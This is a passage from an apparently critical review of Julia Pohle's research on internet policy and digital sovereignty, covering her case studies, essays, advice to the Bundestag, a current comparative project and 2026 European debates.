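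### Rights and the use of case studies

Pohle's next edited issue was about how internet policies affect the people who live under them. *Practicing rights and values in internet policy around the world*, by Kerr, Musiani and Pohle, introduced five papers from a 2018 conference of the media research association IAMCR. It partly traces the history of research in the field, which first concentrated on global bodies such as ICANN and later turned to national and regional regulation. It also covers the history of IAMCR, whose members had contributed background papers to UNESCO's MacBride Commission. Kerr, Musiani and Pohle had all chaired IAMCR's policy section, so their account is sympathetic.

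They argue that governments and companies often reduce broad civil liberties and social values to legal or technical principles when putting them into practice. They also point to a gap in responsibility, because human rights law mainly binds states, but private companies own or operate much of the internet's infrastructure.

The editors observed that most empirical work on internet policy in their discipline consists of case studies, and Pohle's own work fits that description. Her studies record details that a reader could not learn from a final document, such as that two observers controlled the flow of survey responses, or that a ministry built a dispute into its organisational structure. There is no obvious substitute for this kind of detail in explaining how a phrase or a coalition took hold in a particular place.

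The method is much less useful for learning how often such things happen. All three examples in the policy-field essay are ideas that became offices, although the authors accepted that many ideas never do. To learn why some do and others don't, they would also have needed to study failures, such as a topic that ministers discussed for years without creating a unit for it. They planned to compare several countries, which would have helped, but Hösl and Kniep's follow-up studied the same two German ministries again.

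Pohle's studies of policymaking also don't examine what happens once a policy is in use. The policy-field essay traces "Info 2000" as far as the Multimedia Act, but doesn't examine what the act did for companies or internet users. Some of the papers she helped to edit did look at policies' effects. Téwodros Workneh showed how Ethiopia's government used a 2009 counter-terrorism law to stifle expression online. Guy Hoskins compared zero-rating in Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and South Africa. Zero-rating gives people free internet access on conditions such as being limited to certain websites. He found that its effects depended on a mix of local factors, which a study of only one country could easily have missed.

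## Essays and expert advice on digital sovereignty

Pohle's work on digital sovereignty consists mostly of conceptual essays and advice to policymakers, and contains much less new data than her case studies. She sorts the ways people use the term and asks what they hope to gain from it. Her thesis did the same with another vague policy term, the information society.

### The 2020 article with Thorsten Thiel

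In July 2020 the German government announced that it would make digital sovereignty a "leitmotiv" of European digital policy. In *Digital sovereignty*, Pohle and Thiel (2020) tried to explain how sovereignty had become so popular in a field where many had thought it obsolete. Sovereignty usually means that a state is independent of other states and has supreme authority within its territory. Both depend on borders, and data cross borders easily.

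In the 1990s, "cyber exceptionalists" believed that the internet was so different from the physical world that states would lose their power over it. The activist John Perry Barlow put this most famously in his 1996 "Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". Others argued that global networks were too complex for national jurisdictions, that lawmakers were too slow, and that people could escape liability because it was hard to tell who had done what online. Pohle and Thiel answered that the internet had never developed outside the law and owed much to public research and regulation. As it became more commercial, it became easier to control, since companies wanted a less anonymous network for their own reasons.

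Multistakeholder governance was a milder challenge, because it gave states a part in making the rules but not the final say. Pohle and Thiel thought it useful for coordination without binding decisions, but no longer saw it as the future of governance in general. Pohle had been more favourable in her 2016 article on the UN working group, where she defended such processes even when they produced no agreement. In *From multistakeholderism to digital sovereignty* (2024), Pohle and Santaniello pointed out that even democracies that support the multistakeholder model have adopted sovereignty measures that often conflict with it.

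Pohle and Thiel attributed the return of sovereignty to the power of large internet companies and to foreign surveillance. The companies own infrastructure that whole societies rely on and are hard to hold to account politically. After the Snowden disclosures, many governments demanded exclusive national control over data and communications, though they could instead have questioned such concentrations of power in general.

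They then sorted the claims by whose self-determination is at stake:

- **States:** Governments want secure infrastructure and authority over data in their territory. China was the first to develop this idea, and Russia and others adapted it. Western governments came to similar demands mainly through concerns about security.
- **Economies:** Governments want domestic companies to depend less on American and Chinese technology. The main example is Gaia-X, a project that France and Germany announced in 2019 to connect smaller European cloud providers through a shared standard.
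- **Individuals:** People should be able to make their own decisions as citizens, employees and consumers, with the help of encryption, data protection and digital skills. This kind of claim is especially common in Germany.

"Schengen routing" is an example of a digital sovereignty claim about the state. Data sent between two places in Europe may pass through exchange points outside it, where foreign intelligence agencies can intercept the data. Deutsche Telekom, Germany's largest internet provider, proposed keeping this data on European routes. Politicians and the public debated the idea intensely, but it never gained enough political support.

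Pohle and Thiel classed the proposal as data localisation, meaning rules that keep data within a particular area. They noted that supporters of localisation often have motives they don't state, such as easier access for their own police or more revenue for local internet providers. Deutsche Telekom, too, could plausibly have gained from the proposal, which would have done little for a German whose emails were stored on an American company's servers.

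The example helps to explain what they meant by calling sovereignty a "discursive practice". A lawyer can ask whether a state has the authority to regulate a cable, but people who call for digital sovereignty are usually saying what ought to happen, not describing an existing power. They are also saying that the nation, its economy and its citizens are the right units for deciding it. Describing a choice of data routes as a matter of sovereignty turns an engineering question into one about self-determination. Studying such a claim therefore means looking at who makes it and what they use it to justify.

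This explains well how the Chinese government, a German telecoms company and free-software activists can all use the same word. It also lets people criticise the word without taking sides on every measure. Pohle and Thiel insisted that digital sovereignty is not an end in itself. They warned that strengthening it often means building "infrastructures of control", so democracies need ways to hold those who use them to account. But they said little about what that accountability should look like, and ended by calling for more thought about procedures.

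### The foundation paper and the test of policy change

Pohle also wrote a longer paper in 2020, *Digitale Souveränität*, for the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats. In it she matched the same three kinds of claim to areas of government. Claims for the state mainly concern security and home affairs, claims for the economy concern industrial policy, and claims for individuals concern education and consumer protection. She found no coherent strategy behind the claims, and their aims often conflicted.

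Policy bodies disagreed even about who should make individual users "sovereign". In 2013 the IT-Planungsrat, which coordinates information technology between Germany's federal and state governments, made users themselves responsible for acquiring digital skills. In 2017 a consumer advisory council proposed that companies make privacy-friendly settings the default, shorten their terms and conditions and disclose their algorithms.

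Pohle criticised politicians' appeals to European values, which she thought often served to justify security and economic policies that governments already preferred. She recommended a concept of digital sovereignty centred on citizens' democratic self-determination, with real control over how the state uses its powers, and suggested that governments could build on the free-software and digital-rights movements.

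*The Discursive Struggle for Digital Sovereignty* (2024), a study of the Gaia-X project, outlined three possible futures for the EU's digital sovereignty agenda: its competing conceptions could coexist, one could come to dominate, or the agenda could collapse because of its contradictions. Pohle's paper pointed towards the second, since economic and security aims were already crowding out the others.

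She also found little new in the European Commission's work under the label "technological sovereignty". Its aims largely matched those of the Commission's 2015 strategy for a digital single market, updated for newer technologies. If so, mainly the vocabulary had changed, and a study of discourse might be tracking something of little practical importance.

In *Digital sovereignty*, part of a journal issue on nine major areas of EU digital policy, Falkner, Heidebrecht and colleagues (2024) observed that researchers still lacked systematic knowledge of whether policy was changing along with talk of digital sovereignty. They found that it had broadly moved towards more control. This makes Pohle's 2020 finding out of date, though not necessarily wrong at the time, since the EU didn't adopt its main laws on online platforms, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, until 2022.

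It is harder to tell whether talk of digital sovereignty caused the change. Carver (2024) asked this about the EU's external cyber policy in *More bark than bite?*, since officials could have had other reasons for acting. Wenzelburger and König (2025) compared speeches by senior Commission officials and members of the European Parliament in *Sending Signals or Building Bridges?*. Neither group mentioned digital sovereignty very often or tied it closely to specific policies. Wenzelburger and König concluded that the term serves as a common denominator for people within the EU's decision-making system.

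That supports Pohle and Thiel's view that the term is vague, but counts against their description of it as a central element of policy debate, at least in Brussels. Pohle's foundation paper offers a partial answer: EU institutions rarely used "digital sovereignty" and preferred "technological sovereignty" or "strategic autonomy". So the idea may be more common than the phrase.

A more basic limitation of Pohle and Thiel's approach is that analysing discourse cannot show whether anyone has actually gained control. Schengen routing never became policy but left plenty of arguments to analyse, and their method would have worked much the same way if it had been adopted. *Beyond sovereignty as authority*, a study of platform regulation and semiconductors, found that the pursuit of sovereignty had affected both. Pohle's long-standing co-author Musiani also goes beyond political rhetoric, by studying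 how people build and maintain infrastructure and what they fight over as they do so. Pohle and Thiel's approach needs this kind of research alongside it.

### Three dependencies behind Europe's claims

Three years later, in the short essay *The European Strive for Digital Sovereignty*, Pohle (2023) traced the term's wide appeal in Europe to a loss of faith in the "free and open Internet". This was the belief that a global network without central control would spread free speech and equality. Pohle added that this belief had also served American interests by helping the United States export its technology and by making the country look like the internet's selfless guardian. In her account, Europeans lost faith in it as they became aware of three dependencies.

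The Snowden disclosures exposed Europe's dependence on infrastructure and data flows that others controlled. Disinformation and political micro-targeting around the 2016 Brexit referendum and Brazil's 2018 election added to concern about this dependence. Pohle named the EU's General Data Protection Regulation as one result, but the timing doesn't fit very well. The Commission proposed the regulation in January 2012, before the disclosures, and the EU adopted it two months before the referendum. The disclosures may have helped it pass.

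Europe also relied on foreign companies for almost all its digital technologies and services. A few large platforms had become central points of control over data and content, so the internet's open technical standards mattered much less. Pohle saw the two platform laws as a response to this.

The last dependency she described was on a global order shaped by inequality and rivalry. Europeans had long treated the digital divide as a problem for developing countries. The Covid-19 pandemic and the competition between the United States and China made them realise that their own digital development depended on decisions elsewhere. The Commission responded by promoting a European "third way" between the American and Chinese models.

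Pohle used this account to reject two common readings of Europe's claims: that they were digital protectionism, and that they were a drift towards authoritarian control of networks. For the protectionist reading, she cited a 2020 report by Frances Burwell and Kenneth Propp for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, although its subtitle was only a question about whether the EU was building a "Fortress Europe".

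She was right that the fears she described weren't just a pretext, but a government can sincerely worry about dependence and still protect its own companies. Pohle and Thiel had noted that many economic measures aim to help local competitors grow, and Pohle was more suspicious of value-based justifications in her foundation paper than in the essay. She writes in the essay that European policymakers did not yet describe the debate as a search for a new vision of the internet. That interpretation is therefore her own, and she offered no interviews or systematic reading of documents to support it.

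The best part is the ending, where she applied the same scepticism to the alternative, digital sovereignty. The European idea includes human rights and democratic values, but people generally associate "sovereignty" with authority and control. With the number of liberal democracies falling, she thought building a democratic vision on this word was "just as aspirational" as the old faith in the free internet. Blankertz (2026), in *Digitale Souveränität*, was harsher, arguing that the EU's plans copy Donald Trump's logic of might makes right and even deepen existing dependencies. She called for solidarity and collective self-determination instead. Pohle's objection is more cautious because she questions whether the word can support a democratic vision, not whether Europe should reduce its dependencies.

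### Advice to the Bundestag

In October 2023, the Bundestag's digital committee held a hearing on international digital policy while the German government was preparing a strategy on the subject. Pohle's written statement to the committee, *Schriftliche Stellungnahme für den Ausschuss für Digitales des Deutschen Bundestages* (2023), contains more practical advice than the essays.

Pohle began with organisation. The Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry were responsible for cybersecurity, the Digital Ministry for internet governance, the Development Ministry for digital development aid and the Economics Ministry for digital trade. She recommended that the strategy concentrate these responsibilities and set clear rules for coordination, even if the ministries resisted. She also wanted it to be clear who represented Germany in which international talks.

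Pohle clearly drew on her studies of ministries here. She explained that most policy fields form around something to protect, such as health or the climate, but digital policy has no such clearly defined good. Hösl and Kniep had found that officials wanted to protect the internet itself, but Pohle evidently didn't think this wish was enough to settle the ministries' conflicting aims.

She then described three tensions in the pursuit of digital sovereignty, including one between security, economic competitiveness and civil liberties. She said that better coordination could not resolve this tension and that politicians had to set priorities, but she did not say which aim should come first. This is a gap, because the committee could have debated an expert's ranking.

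Europe's position between the United States and China created another tension. Stronger state control is hard to reconcile with the open internet and with multistakeholder bodies such as ICANN. Pohle's most useful recommendation was probably to treat the internet's layers differently, so that managing its basic infrastructure need not follow the same principles as regulating data flows or commercial services. A government could then regulate a social media company, for example, without claiming more power over domain names.

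On China, she advised against defining European sovereignty purely by contrast with authoritarian states. The EU also uses regulation to shape markets and spread its values abroad, which made it harder for the EU to explain why China's efforts to do the same were less proportionate. She proposed dialogue with China in the UN and the G20 alongside closer cooperation with the United States. She didn't discuss what Germany should do if either country made it choose between them.

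The remaining tension was between Europe's economic ambitions and its development aid. People in the Global South had reason to fear that European infrastructure projects, like Chinese ones, would mainly benefit those who built them. Pohle recommended working with partner countries as equals on solutions that fit local needs, and helping non-state groups from those countries take part in international forums and standards bodies.

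Several other proposals were quite specific:

- Public authorities should make open-source software and open data selection criteria in tenders, both in Germany and in development projects.
- The government should involve civil society groups such as Wikimedia and the Chaos Computer Club systematically, instead of consulting them occasionally.
- Tenders should include social and environmental criteria.
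- Cooperation within Europe should have top priority, because Germany has little influence on the global digital order by itself.

### The current project and the talks of 2026

Pohle, Riccardo Nanni and Mauro Santaniello introduced a special issue of the journal *Policy & Internet* with *Unthinking Digital Sovereignty* (2025). They dated the term's rise in popularity to 2016, when Trump was first elected, the EU adopted its data protection regulation and China passed its Cybersecurity Law. Pohle's earlier texts had stressed 2013, the year of Edward Snowden's disclosures. The later date makes the account less centred on Europe and gives more weight to laws than to shock at the disclosures. They also wrote that emerging powers, private organisations and Indigenous groups were developing their own versions of digital sovereignty.

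Her current project, with partners in Paris and Montréal, covers some of this wider field. According to the German research funder DFG, she leads it with Musiani and Stéphane Couture and is the applicant for the German part. The French part began in March 2025 with 422,021 euros and is due to run for 36 months, according to *(Re-)claiming digital sovereignty in discourse, policy and practice*, a project summary from the French research agency ANR.

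The researchers are comparing the EU, France and Germany with the United States and Canada, and with Russia and China. They plan to study laws, technical practices and infrastructure as well as discourse, and to develop a new classification from the results. This plan is a good answer to the objection that the 2020 article dealt mostly with words. The comparison could also show whether the three kinds of claim apply outside Europe or partly reflect the German debate in which Pohle developed them.

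She has also spoken about digital sovereignty to a wider public. In a February 2026 podcast for re:publica, she and the digital-rights activist Markus Beckedahl discussed whether "digital autonomy" is the right term, how civil society can help build independent infrastructure, and what to learn from past failures. At the re:publica conference in May, she spoke on a panel about how the EU could become digitally independent. The other speakers included Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament whose definition of a European "third way" she had quoted in her foundation paper. Two days later, she and Düh held a session called "Digitale Souveränität: Das Bullshit Bingo". Pohle also regularly advises the German government, the European Commission and GIZ, Germany's development agency.

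By then, governments were beginning to settle on definitions. According to Ehmann's *Building European Digital Sovereignty* (2026), EU member states adopted a declaration in Berlin in November 2025 that described digital sovereignty as the ability to act, not as isolation. In June 2026 Germany's digital ministry, the BMDS, published a *Franco-German Joint paper on Digital Sovereignty*, whose shared definition leaves out defence and national security. Köhler-Geib, Plattner and Sinemus (2026), in *Impetus to strengthen digital sovereignty in Germany and Europe*, defined it as an ability of "the state, economy and society", which is close to Pohle and Thiel's three categories. Pohle's statement that Europe had no common definition is therefore less true than it was in 2023, although agreeing on a definition doesn't resolve the conflicts between its parts.

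### Artificial intelligence

Pohle writes very little about AI in these texts. She and Thiel mentioned it once, when they predicted in 2020 that digital sovereignty would become more prominent in politics because of "highly invasive digital technologies" such as AI and the Internet of Things. The summary of her current project repeats this prediction almost word for word. In the foundation paper, Pohle mentioned AI only when describing government programmes and expert reports, and she did not discuss it in the 2023 essay or the Bundestag statement. Couture, one of her research partners, addressed AI more directly in *Sovereign AI, the fragmented internet, data crawlers, and the opacity of consent* (2025), written with Toupin and Borbach. None of Pohle's texts discussed here deals with AI safety or alignment.

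The prediction has held up well, but for a somewhat different reason. "Invasive" suggests technology that watches and influences people, whereas much of the 2026 debate is about access to AI and the ability to compete. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Digitale Außenpolitik* (2026) lists AI cut-offs and threats over the satellite service Starlink as dependencies that endanger national security. *Understanding Digital Sovereignty in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* links the EU's interest in sovereignty to geopolitical tensions and an AI arms race.

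Pohle's earlier worry that economic aims crowd out democratic ones has also returned in the debate about AI. At Germany's 2026 digital summit, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that AI policy was policy for society as a whole. In response, the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026) criticised the near absence of civil society at the summit and described the government's digital policy as mostly industrial policy.
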